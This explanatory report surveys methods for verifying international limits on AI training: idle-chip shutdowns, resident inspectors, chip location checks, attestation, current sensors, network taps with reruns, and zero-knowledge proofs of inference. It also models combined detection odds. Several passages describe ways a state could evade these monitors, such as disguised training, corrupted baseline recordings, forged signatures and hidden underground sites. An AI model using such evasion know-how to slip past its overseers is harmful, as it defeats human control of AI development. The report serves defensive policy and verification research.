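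Talking to the staff may not help much, because the technicians who replace broken parts don't need to know what the chips are computing, and the people who started the job could be in another city. A display in the control room shows only what the operator's software reports. Some changes to the network are also invisible from the hall. If cables already connect two groups of chips, the operator can join the groups by changing the settings on a switch.

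Inspectors can still test some workload claims indirectly, by checking that the wiring is unsuitable for large training runs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests dividing chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry text to and from customers but not the data that chips exchange in training. Inspectors would need physical access to confirm this arrangement but wouldn't need to see any code.

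How well this works depends on the training limit. At 40% of peak speed, one group of 128 H100s would need about 62 years to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP, but only 228 days to complete one of 10^24 FLOP. Training methods that need less communication would also weaken the restriction.

### Switching the chips off

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* would require operators to switch off chips whose use nobody could verify. The agency would decide when this was necessary, and inspectors or another approved method would confirm that the chips stayed off.

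Resident inspectors are well suited to checking that a hall stays switched off. They can seal its circuit breakers, and the hall should be quiet and cool. A single eight-chip server draws about 10 kilowatts and has loud fans, so someone nearby would notice even a small restart. Inspectors would not have to distinguish permitted from prohibited work, because any running server would be a violation.

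An operator might only have to switch off some of its chips. If a site with 100,000 H100s kept only 10,000 running, its breakout time for a run of 10^26 FLOP would rise from 29 days to 292. Those 10,000 chips could still serve customers, and inspectors would have ten times as long to detect a violation.

However, the host could expel the inspectors and switch the chips back on. Other governments would know immediately that something was wrong, but they might have only those 29 days to respond. Scher and colleagues estimate that if countries dismantled their chips and the supply chain, rebuilding might take a decade or more. They accept the shorter warning time so that people can keep using existing AI models.

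### The cost of idle chips

States could send residents as soon as they agreed on access, and the residents could begin with simple equipment, as inspectors did at Votkinsk. Scher and colleagues expect it would take another two to five years to develop on-chip monitoring mechanisms secure enough to resist a capable state cheating in secret. Retrofitting existing chips might then take one or two more years, if inspectors were already tracking them. Without an acceptable substitute, some chips could be idle for three to seven years. States could shorten the wait by accepting less secure mechanisms, which might be ready within months.

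At the 2025 price given earlier, an H100 costs about $31,250. If it loses all its value evenly over five years, each year it sits idle while waiting wastes roughly $6,250. For a site with 100,000 H100s, worth $3.1 billion in total, that is roughly $625 million a year, minus about $100 million saved on electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. The site would also lose profit from customers.

These costs would give operators a strong reason to accept more intrusive checks. They would also give governments a reason to declare weak checks good enough, especially if their own companies owned the idle chips.

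### Inspectors with full access

Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic about what people can verify, and argue that greater access can often substitute for missing technology. Inspectors with the right skills could read the training code, question the engineers who wrote it, and re-run part of a job to see whether the results match. Even temporary access to code would help, because inspectors could record the power use of jobs they had examined and look for the same patterns in later jobs. The draft treaty would also place auditors inside some high-risk organizations, such as former AI research groups, to check for banned research.

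With access like this, inspectors wouldn't need to examine every job. If a prohibited run used 10% of a site's chips, 22 checks of random chips at random times would give a 90% chance of catching it. That assumes each check reveals what the chip is doing. An operator could show inspectors harmless code while the chip ran something else, so the inspectors would need to re-run some of the work on computers that both sides trust.

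According to Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority, the IAEA and Japan have jointly operated a safeguards laboratory at Rokkasho since 2005. Inspectors can analyze plutonium samples there without shipping them to Austria. A data center could similarly have a small room of trusted computers where inspectors re-run declared work without the code leaving the site. But Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computers "a tall order", and sabotage is probably harder to rule out in a computer than in a laboratory instrument.

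Political resistance may be an even bigger obstacle. Baker notes that states have accepted inspectors near sensitive nuclear sites, but thinks AI verification still needs methods that protect private data. The Soviet Union never let the Americans into the Votkinsk plant, and even an X-ray of a canister outside its gate caused a diplomatic crisis. The United States and China would probably be at least as reluctant to show each other the code of their best models.

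Commercial data centers in other countries might be more open, since their operators have fewer military secrets to protect. Full access can even be convenient for an operator. Ehinger and Johnson report that staff at the Karlsruhe plant had less work because inspectors had open access to the files they needed.

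## What does hardware-based monitoring add?

Hardware-based monitoring can show what a chip is computing, which a resident inspector can't see. The tools for checking inference improved a lot during 2026, and at least one now works on a model with 400 billion parameters. None is ready to monitor a hostile government's data center, and the tools for checking training are less developed.

| Method | What it can show | State in late 2026 |
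|---|---|---|
| Location check | Whether a declared chip is in roughly the right place | Software exists for willing customers |
| Signed report from the chip | Which program the chip loaded | In commercial use, but weak against an owner who tampers with the hardware |
| Current sensor | Whether a chip's electricity use fits the declared kind of work | Promising experiment |
| Network recording and rerunning | Whether a declared job really produced the recorded output | Prototypes and draft designs |
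| Cryptographic proof | Whether a particular model produced a particular reply | Working prototypes, at a high cost in computing |

All five need access to the chips or their cables, so they are no help in finding an undeclared site.

### Timing a chip's replies

In a location check, a server at a known address sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends the result back, and the server times the round trip. Signals in optical fiber cover about 200 km per millisecond, and the signal has to travel both ways, so:

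maximum distance in km ≈ 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds

A reply after 5 milliseconds puts the chip within 500 km of the server, and replies to several servers narrow the area further. The operator can delay a reply but can't make the signal travel faster, so a chip can appear farther away than it is but not much nearer. (Radio signals are about 50% faster than signals in fiber, which a cautious verifier would allow for.)

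Checking a chip's location by timing its replies to a server works well over long distances but badly near a border. Shanghai is about 3,800 km from Singapore, so a chip smuggled to Shanghai would need at least about 38 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore by fiber. Hong Kong and Shenzhen are about 30 km apart, which adds 0.3 milliseconds to the round trip, and ordinary network delays can easily hide a difference that small.

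Reuters reported in December 2025 that NVIDIA had built location software of this kind, which customers could choose to install. An NVIDIA official said it was about as accurate as other internet-based location services. That should usually be enough to identify the country, which is what American export officials care about most. But a treaty register lists addresses, and someone could move a chip to a secret building 50 km away without failing the check. A trusted server inside the declared data center could set a much tighter limit on the chip's distance, if the chip always takes about the same time to reply.

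The check also fails if someone extracts the chip's key, because another device at the declared address could then respond in its place. MIRI warns that a well-resourced attacker could extract the key from current chips, so this weakness matters more for a treaty between rival states than for catching ordinary smugglers.

### Signed reports from the chip

Auditors can use the same kind of key to verify a chip's software. When a protected machine starts, its hardware computes a hash of the program it is loading and signs the hash. An auditor checks the signature and compares the hash with the published hash of a program whose source code anyone can read. Engineers call this *attestation*. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) explains that public logs can preserve these signed hashes, so auditors can later check what ran on a given day.

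AI companies already use attestation to sell "private inference", in which only the approved program can read a customer's prompt. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA make the hardware, and OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was testing such a service.

A treaty could adapt this to usage reports. States would first agree on a program that runs only approved models and counts the operations each chip performs. The chip would certify that it had loaded this program, and the program would sign a weekly total of operations. An auditor who trusted the chip could then accept the total without seeing any prompts or model weights.

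The value of hardware-based monitoring depends largely on whether the auditor should trust the chip. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, lists several problems with attestation. It requires trust in the chip's designer, its manufacturer and whoever manages the keys. It typically offers limited protection against a sophisticated attacker who can physically tamper with the machine, and a state inspecting its own data centers would have unrestricted physical access. Current versions are also mostly impractical for the largest models, whose weights take up several terabytes.

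The United States and China would find it especially hard to trust each other's chip manufacturers. China would have to believe that NVIDIA had not given its keys to the American government, and the United States would have to believe the same of Huawei and the Chinese government. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft that describes a monitoring system for rival states, assumes that governments won't trust commercial vendors to resist foreign governments, or even their own. The system therefore doesn't rely on attestation alone.

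Signed reports also depend on sound cryptography. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They didn't name the algorithms, so outsiders can't yet tell whether the weaknesses affect the signatures that AI chips use. Both companies believe the newer American post-quantum standards are unaffected. Earlier that week, eight technology companies and the US government had urged a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI #197*).

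If a chip's signature scheme failed, a state could forge the chip's reports without opening it. Replacing the scheme could also be slow, because manufacturers build some keys permanently into the hardware. A treaty that relies on signed reports should probably require chips whose keys and signature methods can be replaced, or have a second method ready.

### Measuring current from outside

Sensors outside the chip avoid most of these problems because the verifying body can build them itself. Their readings are less detailed than a log, but this can be an advantage, since a measurement of electrical current reveals less about a company's model.

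In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used a Rogowski coil, a loop that fits around a cable and measures the changing current inside, to record 23.4 hours of GPU current while the hardware was idle, training or running inference. He then fitted a model only to the permitted activity, idle time and inference, so that it would flag anything that looked different. This design doesn't need examples of prohibited training or advance knowledge of how someone might disguise it.

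Kimpson also tried five ways of disguising training. The model flagged at least 99.9% of the short windows of prohibited training, including the disguised ones. He also ran the model as a continuous monitor while the GPU alternated between declared inference and hidden training. The model detected all 188 hidden episodes, with a median delay of 3 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

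A three-second delay is far better than anything inspectors could manage, and it would be fast enough even for a site that could finish a prohibited run in hours. The false alarm rate is a bigger concern. If every GPU had its own sensor and the rate stayed the same, a site with 10,000 GPUs would produce:

10,000 ÷ 8.8 ≈ 1,136 false alarms an hour

That is more than 27,000 alarms a day. The rate is very uncertain because it is estimated from a single alarm. The 95% confidence interval for the same site is about 29 to 6,300 alarms an hour, and even 29 an hour is too many for inspectors to investigate one by one.

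The verifying body would have to combine readings from many GPUs, because a large training run uses many at once, whereas false alarms might be scattered at random. At Kimpson's rate, 10,000 GPUs would produce about 19 false alarms a minute. If inspectors responded only when at least 50 GPUs raised an alarm in the same minute, and false alarms were independent, chance alone would trigger a response less than once a century. A prohibited run on 1,000 GPUs would still pass the threshold almost immediately.

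A run on 30 GPUs might not pass it. But 30 H100s would need more than two and a half years to complete a run of 10^24 FLOP, and their sensors would raise alarms throughout, so inspectors could also look for individual GPUs with too many alarms. The independence assumption is more worrying, because a software update could change the current drawn by every GPU in the building at once and set off thousands of sensors even though nobody was training anything.

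The monitor also depends on a complete and honest recording of permitted work. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recording, the problem was obvious because the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of declared idle time. But if the operator secretly runs training while the verifier is recording, the monitor may learn to treat training as normal. It could then miss hidden training later without raising any alarms on declared work that would reveal the problem.

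Resident inspectors could reduce this risk by supervising the recording, but they would have to know what the chips were running at the time. They could perhaps load an approved model themselves, or rerun some of the work on a separate computer. The operator would need a new recording whenever it introduced a model or chip with a different current pattern, which could be every few weeks at a busy data center. Each new recording would be another opportunity to corrupt the monitor.

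### Recording traffic and rerunning a sample

A sensor on a network cable can collect much more detailed evidence. Its simplest use is measuring the volume of traffic, which is normally much heavier during training. For example, if a treaty limited each rack to 10 megabytes per second, a rack would need about 28 hours to send one full update for a trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter. Training methods that communicate less would weaken this limit, just as they weaken the wiring restrictions that resident inspectors might check.

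The working draft of a system for rival states goes further and records what passes through the cables. It involves roughly these steps:

1. A small device called a network tap copies the data entering and leaving the operator's servers and computes hashes of it.
2. The verifier receives the signed hashes, and the operator keeps the data itself.
3. The operator declares which job each stretch of traffic belongs to.
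4. The verifier later picks some of the hashes at random, and the operator has to produce the matching data.
5. An isolated computer at the site reruns the chosen jobs and reports only whether they match the declaration.

The operator can't invent a harmless job afterwards, because the job's data would not match the hashes. It also can't behave well only on the jobs that will be checked, because the verifier chooses them after they have run.

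Random selection also keeps the cost down. A verifier that reruns one job in 10,000 has a 90% chance of selecting at least one of 23,025 false jobs, according to the sampling formula used for chip inspections. A reply of 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) takes about 3.4 × 10^13 FLOP on a model that uses 17 billion parameters for each token. So 23,025 false jobs of that size would give the operator less than a millionth of the computing needed for a run of 10^24 FLOP.

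The calculation assumes that no job can secretly use much more computing than the operator declares. The verifier therefore has to account for the chips' time as well as their output. This is difficult because a chip could train between customer requests and send nothing through a monitored cable. A single server with eight H100s is not a great concern, because it would take about ten years to reach 10^24 FLOP. But NVIDIA sells racks that join 72 newer chips, with the combined computing power of roughly 165 H100s, and one such rack could reach that total in about half a year.

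Checking the chips' memory might prevent this. At the May workshop, Mauricio Baker of the research organization RAND outlined an approach that uses memory challenges or proofs of erasure. In a memory challenge, the verifier could send enough random data to fill a machine's memory and then ask for it back. A machine that was secretly storing a partly trained model would not have room for all the data. The operator would have to answer these challenges often enough that little hidden training could take place between them.

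As with training transcripts, exact reruns are hard. GPUs can produce slightly different results when they add the same numbers in a different order, and some models divide their work among specialized parts in ways that vary from run to run. At the workshop, Roy Rinberg presented a prototype that overcomes these problems for inference. Even so, some mismatches will come from faulty equipment or bugs, and a state caught cheating could blame a malfunction. The working draft recommends testing the system for common errors beforehand and agreeing on a procedure that gradually reveals more evidence until both sides know whether a mismatch was an accident.

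The draft's design uses existing components and could be added to data centers without replacing their chips. It still requires inspectors to confirm that the taps are on the right cables, watch who enters the building, and check that no other cable or radio link bypasses the taps. A state would probably need resident inspectors, or an equally secure system of cameras and sensors, before other governments could rely on the recordings.

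### Proving a reply cryptographically

A verifier could use a cryptographic proof to check a job without an isolated computer or a rerun. In a *zero-knowledge proof*, the operator shows that a calculation followed certain rules while keeping some of its inputs secret. For AI inference, the operator would keep a model's weights secret while proving that this particular model produced a particular reply.

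Proofs for large models were far too slow to be practical until recently. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* cites an earlier preprint that reports 150 seconds per token for a model with 8 billion parameters on one processor core. At that speed, a reply of 1,000 tokens would take almost two days. In August 2026, the startup Attestable announced a much faster system, but it was limited to 16,000 tokens, and its published results came from early tests on a single H100.

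Anthropic released its own prototype, FlashProve, in November, with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. The operator first commits to a set of model weights, which takes about 39 minutes and produces a 6.5-megabyte file that identifies the model without revealing it. The operator then generates a proof for each reply. Anyone with the file can check the proof, and the check should fail if the model or the reply has been changed.

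Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports results for Llama 4 Maverick, an open model that uses about 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token. One H100 with 24 processor cores can generate proofs for about 110 tokens per second. The proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in about 20 seconds. Generating proofs takes about 72 times as much GPU time per token as simply running the model, or 94 times at the heaviest load tested.

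A company that used 1,000 GPUs to serve customers would therefore need at least 72,000 more to prove every reply. Fortunately, a verifier could choose replies at random after the company had committed to them, just as it would for reruns:

| Share of replies proved | Extra GPUs per 1,000 serving customers | False replies before a 90% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| All | 72,000–94,000 | 1 |
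| 1 in 1,000 | 72–94 | 2,302 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 7–9 | 23,025 |

If one reply in 10,000 were proved, the proofs would add less than 1% to the number of GPUs needed. FlashProve's overhead makes it impractical for every customer request, but at this rate it would be much less of an obstacle for a treaty. One commitment covers about 16 million proofs, so it would last for about 160 billion replies.

A bigger limitation is that a proof covers only the reply it accompanies. Suppose a site has 10,000 chips, and its proved replies account for the work of 6,000. The other 4,000 could be idle, broken or training a new model, and FlashProve can't show which. A verifier would need network recordings or current sensors to check those chips. It would also need a list of approved models, because an operator could generate valid proofs for a prohibited one.

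The proofs also have to match the software that companies use. FlashProve replaces the model with a version that uses only whole numbers, but commercial systems use other number formats and can give slightly different answers. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) adapts the method to systems as companies already run them. In tests on five models, it accepted all of about 3.8 million pieces of honest computation. An ordinary processor could check one kind of 8-megabyte proof in about 10 milliseconds.

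*Sable* (2026), another new system, reproduces a language model's output exactly, but its proofs are not zero-knowledge. A company that used them for a secret model would leak the weights after about 20,000 proofs, so Sable is suitable for auditing models whose weights are already public. FlashProve's proofs hide the weights and are 6 to 27 times smaller.

FlashProve's designers used the proof assistant Lean to prove that their protocol works as intended, but they do not promise that the paper's description, the Lean protocol and the running program match exactly. Experts from both sides of a treaty would have to compare the three. Unlike experts inspecting a chip, they could read every line of the checking program and run it on their own computers.

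Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that proofs of inference could help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development. For now, their most likely use is commercial, because customers want to know that they are getting the model they paid for and companies want to detect tampering with their servers. That demand could fund much of the work on these proofs before any treaty exists.

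### Inference only, or training too?

Most of these tools recognize inference better than they distinguish permitted from prohibited training. This has led to a dispute about what to develop first. *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) defines *inference-only verification* as checking that monitored chips do nothing except run permitted models. This check could support a worldwide pause on training. *Training verification* means checking that training obeys agreed restrictions, such as a maximum number of FLOP, so some training could continue.

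AI 2040, which contains Plan A, recommends starting with inference-only verification and adding verified training later. The technical case for this order is strong. Each reply from a fixed model is a small, separate job that a verifier with the model can repeat using at most a few megabytes of text. A training step for a trillion-parameter model starts from at least 10 terabytes of data, and its result becomes the starting point for the next step. An inference-only rule also makes the task of Kimpson's monitor simpler, because it can flag all training. If a treaty allowed some training, the monitor would have to distinguish permitted runs from prohibited ones, even though the two might draw almost the same current.

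Inference-only verification would also make a pause much cheaper. As David (in Somerville) points out in *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026), the tools aren't ready to deploy, so a treaty that paused training today would probably mean shutting down data centers and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let the data centers reopen to serve customers, avoiding most of the cost of idle chips.

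*Introducing Plan A* estimates that the plan's monitoring technology could be ready in one to two years. This is shorter than the two to five years that Scher and colleagues expect for secure mechanisms inside chips, probably because external equipment doesn't require new chip designs. Nobody has tested the plan's technology in a large data center against a determined government.

Lui warns against staking most of the technical and political effort on inference-only verification, though she doesn't think it is useless and isn't calling for an immediate push into training verification. One good reason for caution is that few proposals would ban all training. The MIRI agreement, *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre's essay all allow runs below their limits, and Dean and Larsen would let companies continue some research on more capable models. Inference-only tools can't enforce these rules on the chips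 that do the permitted training. If governments relied on such tools and later wanted a limit rather than a complete stop, they would have no way to verify it.

A complete stop to training could also become harder to maintain over time. Developers use training to fix security flaws and make models safer, not only more capable, so they would presumably ask for exceptions. Every exception would need training verification or inspectors who could read the code. Allowing inference also leaves a loophole, because a model can generate training data for other models, and on a monitored chip this would look like permitted inference. A state could then use that data on unmonitored chips, so the verifier would need some control over what the model was used for and where its output went.

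Verifying training is much more demanding. A verifier has to know which model a run started from, count the run's operations, and add up separate runs that are really parts of one larger run. Under the MIRI agreement, it would also have to check that the code used only approved methods. The research on training transcripts covers parts of this, and groups at the University of Birmingham and the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab have discussed using zero-knowledge proofs to show how much computing a training run used. The May workshop's report still lists training verification as a direction for future research.

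The two approaches can share equipment. A network tap records traffic the same way whether servers are training models or serving customers, and the working draft is meant to support rules about either. Governments could install taps under an inference-only agreement and allow limited training once there was a reliable way to check it. They would have to plan for training from the start, because it produces far more traffic than inference and a tap built only for inference might not keep up.

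## How much confidence do the steps give together?

Together, the steps could eventually give high confidence that a state isn't misusing a declared cluster. They give much less confidence that it has no hidden cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents, and very little that it has no hidden cluster of 1,000. Adding more kinds of checks helps only if a state can't defeat them all in the same way. Governments would still have to decide how much doubt to accept.

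### Combining the checks

Suppose three measures have a 50%, 40% and 30% chance of detecting a hidden data center within a year. These figures are illustrations. If the measures are independent, so that the failure of one doesn't make the others more likely to fail, the site escapes only if all three miss it:

detection probability = 1 − (1 − 0.5) × (1 − 0.4) × (1 − 0.3) = 79%

Now suppose there is a 30% chance that the state has found one method of concealment that defeats all three. The combined chance falls to 0.7 × 79%, or about 55%. If the same method also works against a fourth measure with a 50% chance, adding that measure raises the total only to 63%, and no number of further measures could raise it above 70%. (If the three original figures already allow for the shared weakness, the answer is about 65% instead of 55%.)

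An underground data center with its own generators is a plausible example of such a method, because satellites can't see it and it leaves no utility records. Koopmanschap and Barten treat satellite images and power records as independent, because a building that looks ordinary may still draw an unusual amount of power. That seems reasonable for a company that has rented an old warehouse, but a government could evade both checks by building one such underground site.

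Human sources can fail together too. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes its six layers of verification as largely independent, but a government that hand-picks loyal staff would weaken two of them, whistleblower programs and staff interviews.

On the other hand, concealment can create new evidence. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether a state could hide 100,000 H100-equivalents in the sea. Sensors could probably pick up the heat only in very shallow or calm water. But large training runs currently need a lot of hands-on maintenance, which is extremely difficult underwater. Underwater microphones or drones might also detect that work. The paper concludes that no single method rules out an underwater site, but several together make one much harder to hide. Underground sites are easier to maintain than underwater ones,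 and their construction can pass for mining, but they may be easier to find once built.

How much confidence a repeated measure adds also depends on independence. A 30% chance of detection each year becomes 83% over five years if each year's chance is independent of the others. But if the 30% is the chance that the state made a mistake when it hid the building, analysts who missed the site in the first year will probably miss it in the fifth.

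### What an alarm means

Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that a verifying body thinks there is a 5% chance that a state is cheating. Its measures raise an alarm for 80% of cheating states and 5% of honest ones. In 2,000 such cases, 100 states would be cheating, and 80 of them would set off an alarm. Another 95 alarms would come from the 1,900 honest states. Only 80 of the 175 alarms would be genuine, so an alarm raises the chance of cheating from 5% to about 46%. If there is no alarm, the chance falls to about 1%, because 20 of the 1,825 states that set off no alarm would be cheating.

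The result depends heavily on how suspicious a government was to begin with:

| Chance of cheating beforehand | After an alarm | After silence |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14% | 0.2% |
| 5% | 46% | 1% |
| 20% | 80% | 5% |

An ally of the accused state and that state's main rival could therefore see the same alarm, agree on how reliable the equipment is, and still reach opposite conclusions. Panda and McKeon advise against worst-case thinking in verification. A government that is already almost certain of cheating will get little reassurance from the absence of alarms, however good the sensors are.

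Combining measures also produces more false alarms. If each of the three measures in the first example has a 5% false alarm rate, and the false alarms are independent, an honest state has a 14% chance of setting off at least one. With a 5% prior chance of cheating, an alarm from any of the three would be genuine only about 23% of the time. If the verifying body waited until two measures agreed, about 72% of its alarms would be genuine, but its chance of detecting a cheating state would drop from 79% to 35%.

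It is usually better to respond to a single alarm with an investigation, because a 46% chance of cheating doesn't come close to justifying sanctions but is far too high to ignore. Suppose inspectors who visit the site would confirm a real violation 90% of the time and would report a violation 2% of the time when there is none. If they report a violation, the chance of cheating rises from 46% to about 97%. If they find nothing, it falls to about 8%, still above the verifying body's initial estimate of 5%.

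The investigation has to use different evidence from what raised the alarm. If an analyst mistakes a cold-storage warehouse for a data center in a satellite image, a second analyst may well misread the same image, but an inspector who goes inside will see that it isn't a data center. The visit also has to happen quickly, because a large site could finish a prohibited run within weeks.

Ifft (2014), in *Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions*, argues that states should learn to see challenge inspections as a way to resolve ambiguities, not necessarily as accusations. That would make it easier to follow up an alarm that is probably false. But an inspection that finds nothing doesn't always settle the matter. Ifft recalls that it took a long time to convince people that Iraq had no Scud missiles left, even though Scuds are large and inspectors had unlimited access.

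### Five steps against three violations

The table shows how likely each step is to detect each of three violations. "Measured" means somebody has tested the step, even if only on a small scale. "Estimated" means the entry was calculated or inferred from how the step works. Cluster sizes are in H100-equivalents.

| Step | Misuse of a declared cluster | Hidden cluster of 10,000 | Hidden cluster of 1,000 |
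|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations | Almost no chance alone (estimated) | Almost no chance alone (estimated) | Almost no chance alone (estimated) |
| Remote sensing | Very low (estimated) | High without concealment (measured); with concealment, unknown | Low (measured, on four small sites) |
| Periodic inspections | 15% for a 29-day run, with two random visits a year and no records (estimated) | Depends on tips (unknown) | Depends on tips (unknown) |
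| Resident inspectors | High for moved or rewired chips, low for prohibited workloads (estimated) | Almost no chance (estimated) | Almost no chance (estimated) |
| Hardware-based monitoring | High in experiments (measured); against a hostile state, unknown | Almost no chance (estimated) | Almost no chance (estimated) |

The measured entries rest on little evidence. Remote sensing depends mostly on Clymer's one classifier, and no one has tested Kimpson's current sensor against a government trying to evade it. Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested a different kind of monitor in five rounds of competition with an evader. The monitor used readings that GPUs already report, such as power, temperature and utilization, and had no access to the model or its data. The evader tried 20 families of disguises to hide training runs. The monitor classified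 about 95% of the work correctly on average when tested on disguises it had not been trained on, but it caught fewer than 90% of cases in five of the 20 families. An operator who controls the machine might also be able to falsify the readings.

Resident inspectors and hardware monitors add a lot of confidence in the first column because they are inside the declared building. They add almost nothing in the other two because the verifying body can't place them in a building it doesn't know about. Suppose the five steps, from declarations up, have a 0%, 5%, 15%, 20% and 90% chance of detecting misuse of a declared cluster. For a hidden cluster of 10,000, suppose the chances are 0%, 40%, 20%, 0% and 0%. If the measures are independent, moving from the third step to the fifth raises the chance of detecting misuse from 19% to 94%, while the chance of detecting the hidden cluster stays at 52%. These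 figures are invented, but the real ones would probably show a similar gap.

A state that wanted to cheat would presumably notice the gap and build a hidden site, so the confidence that matters is closer to 52% than to 94%. If better monitoring of declared clusters simply drives cheating elsewhere, the highest steps could look more reassuring than they should. Koopmanschap and Barten similarly argue that a system unable to find hidden facilities monitors only the compute that states choose to show. They still don't recommend putting all research into finding hidden sites, because progress there may be harder.

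The upper steps help indirectly against hidden clusters. If inspectors and sensors stop a state from moving chips out of declared buildings, it can only fill a hidden one with chips it concealed before the treaty began or smuggled in later. Both sources are limited, and good tracking of new chips would mostly prevent the smuggling. A hidden cluster would also become less useful as its chips aged and broke, unless the state had hidden plenty of spares.

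The history of arms control shows a similar divide. According to Ifft, the United States and Russia have high confidence in their counts of each other's deployed strategic missiles, launchers and bombers. By contrast, inspectors found most of Iraq's illegal weapons activities only after the first Gulf War gave them access to the sites. A dissident group revealed Iran's undeclared uranium enrichment, and the world learned about illegal Soviet anthrax production because a leak killed people nearby. Routine verification didn't expose any of these programs. Verifiers can't rely on a defector or an accident, so the unknown entries in the table may be hard to replace with numbers.

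### Estimates of covert projects

Few published models put numbers on hidden AI projects. Parshall's calculation of random visits is one, but it covers a private developer, not a state hiding its own chips.

The AI Futures Project published a supplement on covert AI projects alongside the Plan A scenario. One branch of the scenario assumes a secret project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents, out of roughly 200 million in the world at the start of 2029. The group expects such a project to progress slowly, because compute is a major driver of progress and lawful AI research would have about 200 times as much. That advantage would shrink if the secret project could copy lawful developers' better algorithms.

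Whether 500,000 is a small number depends on the treaty's aim. If the aim is to stop one country from overtaking the rest, a project with 0.25% of the world's compute may not matter much. But the same project could complete a training run above 10^26 FLOP in about six days, so it would matter if the treaty is meant to prevent any such run.

The AI Futures Project also estimates how much of the world's compute would escape monitoring under Plan A. The optimistic end of its 80% confidence interval is 0.1%. That share of today's stock would be about 44,000 H100-equivalents, which could complete the same run in a little over two months if they were all in one place. These figures don't measure how soon anyone would find compute that a state had hidden.

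### Three inspections or seven

In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) draws a warning for AI from the negotiations over a nuclear test ban. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of some tremors. The Soviet Union worried that the inspectors would also spy. In early 1963, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was offering three on-site inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven.

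Both sides' numbers came out of bargaining. In a letter to Khrushchev in the American Presidency Project's archive, President Kennedy wrote that the United States had previously insisted on 12 to 20 inspections and had come down to between eight and ten. He had hoped that the Soviet Union would raise its figure of two or three. There also seems to have been a misunderstanding. According to the notes to the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State*, in April 1963 Washington prepared its ambassador to say, if the question arose, that it had never meant to suggest it would accept only two to four. That month a newspaper report in Papers Past, *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, described a new Western plan believed to allow 30 inspections in total, or slightly more than four a year.

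The negotiations for a complete ban failed. The treaty that the two countries signed later that year left out underground tests, the kind that needed intrusive verification.

Daley points out that no technical expert had derived either number. Each reflected a political judgment about how much uncertainty a government should accept. An illustration shows why seismology alone couldn't settle the argument. Suppose instruments record 70 suspicious tremors a year, and inspectors choose which to visit at random and always recognize a test:

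| Secret tests among 70 tremors | Chance of finding at least one with three inspections | With seven inspections |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 10% |
| 10 | 37% | 68% |

Neither three nor seven inspections is enough if a single secret test would be a disaster. If only a long series of tests would matter, seven is much better than three, and even three might then deter a cautious government. Better seismometers would shorten the list of 70 tremors, but someone would still have to tell the experts which row of the table mattered.

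Daley expects the same arguments over AI. Negotiators would have to decide how large an undeclared training run the system must detect, with what probability, and how quickly. He uses *cavity decoupling* to show how people can exploit uncertainty. In this method, a state explodes a bomb inside a large underground cavity to weaken the seismic signal. The method was real, but how well it would work depended on uncertain assumptions about geology, construction and containment. Opponents of a test ban could choose the assumptions most favorable to a cheat and argue that any remaining possibility of cheating made the treaty unacceptable. Supporters could emphasize how difficult decoupling was and what would happen to a state that got caught. People debating an AI treaty could easily argue about an underwater data center in the same way.

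### Catching what matters in time

American officials later defended a standard that accepts some undetected cheating. Paul Nitze, an arms control adviser to President Reagan, said in a December 1987 speech that verification is effective if it detects any militarily significant violation in time for the other side to respond. The speech is reproduced in the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988).

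Nitze admitted that nobody could guarantee the Soviet Union would not hide a missile banned by the INF Treaty. Even a chance of such a guarantee would have required letting inspectors go anywhere at any time, and the United States did not want to give Soviet inspectors that right on American soil. But he argued that the Soviet Union couldn't test hidden missiles, train troops to use them or maintain bases for them without being noticed, so a few missiles in a barn would not amount to a useful force.

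The Soviet Union declared 650 SS-20 missiles, and the US secretary of state accepted that figure. In February 1988, the *New York City Tribune* reported that the defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff had asked the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency to lower his own estimate. If officials disagree about how many missiles existed before a treaty, they will also disagree about whether any are missing afterwards. AI treaty negotiators would face a similar dispute over the millions of chips with no publicly known owner.

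Other critics objected to the standard itself. *The Verification Issue*, a Cold War paper from the Heritage Foundation, argued that verification had not deterred Soviet violations and that many of them were militarily significant. Its main examples were a missile-tracking radar and the SS-25 missile, which it called a breach of the SALT II treaty. A government that calls a violation insignificant may simply want to avoid a confrontation.

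Nitze's argument about hidden missiles applies only partly to chips. A hidden cluster doesn't need flight tests, troops or bases, and its product is a file that someone can copy in minutes. But under a limit of 10^26 FLOP, a hidden site with 1,000 H100-equivalents would need eight years to complete a prohibited run, so a verifying body could tolerate a low chance of finding it in any one year. Under MIRI's much lower limit, the same site would be a significant violation and would leave little time to respond.

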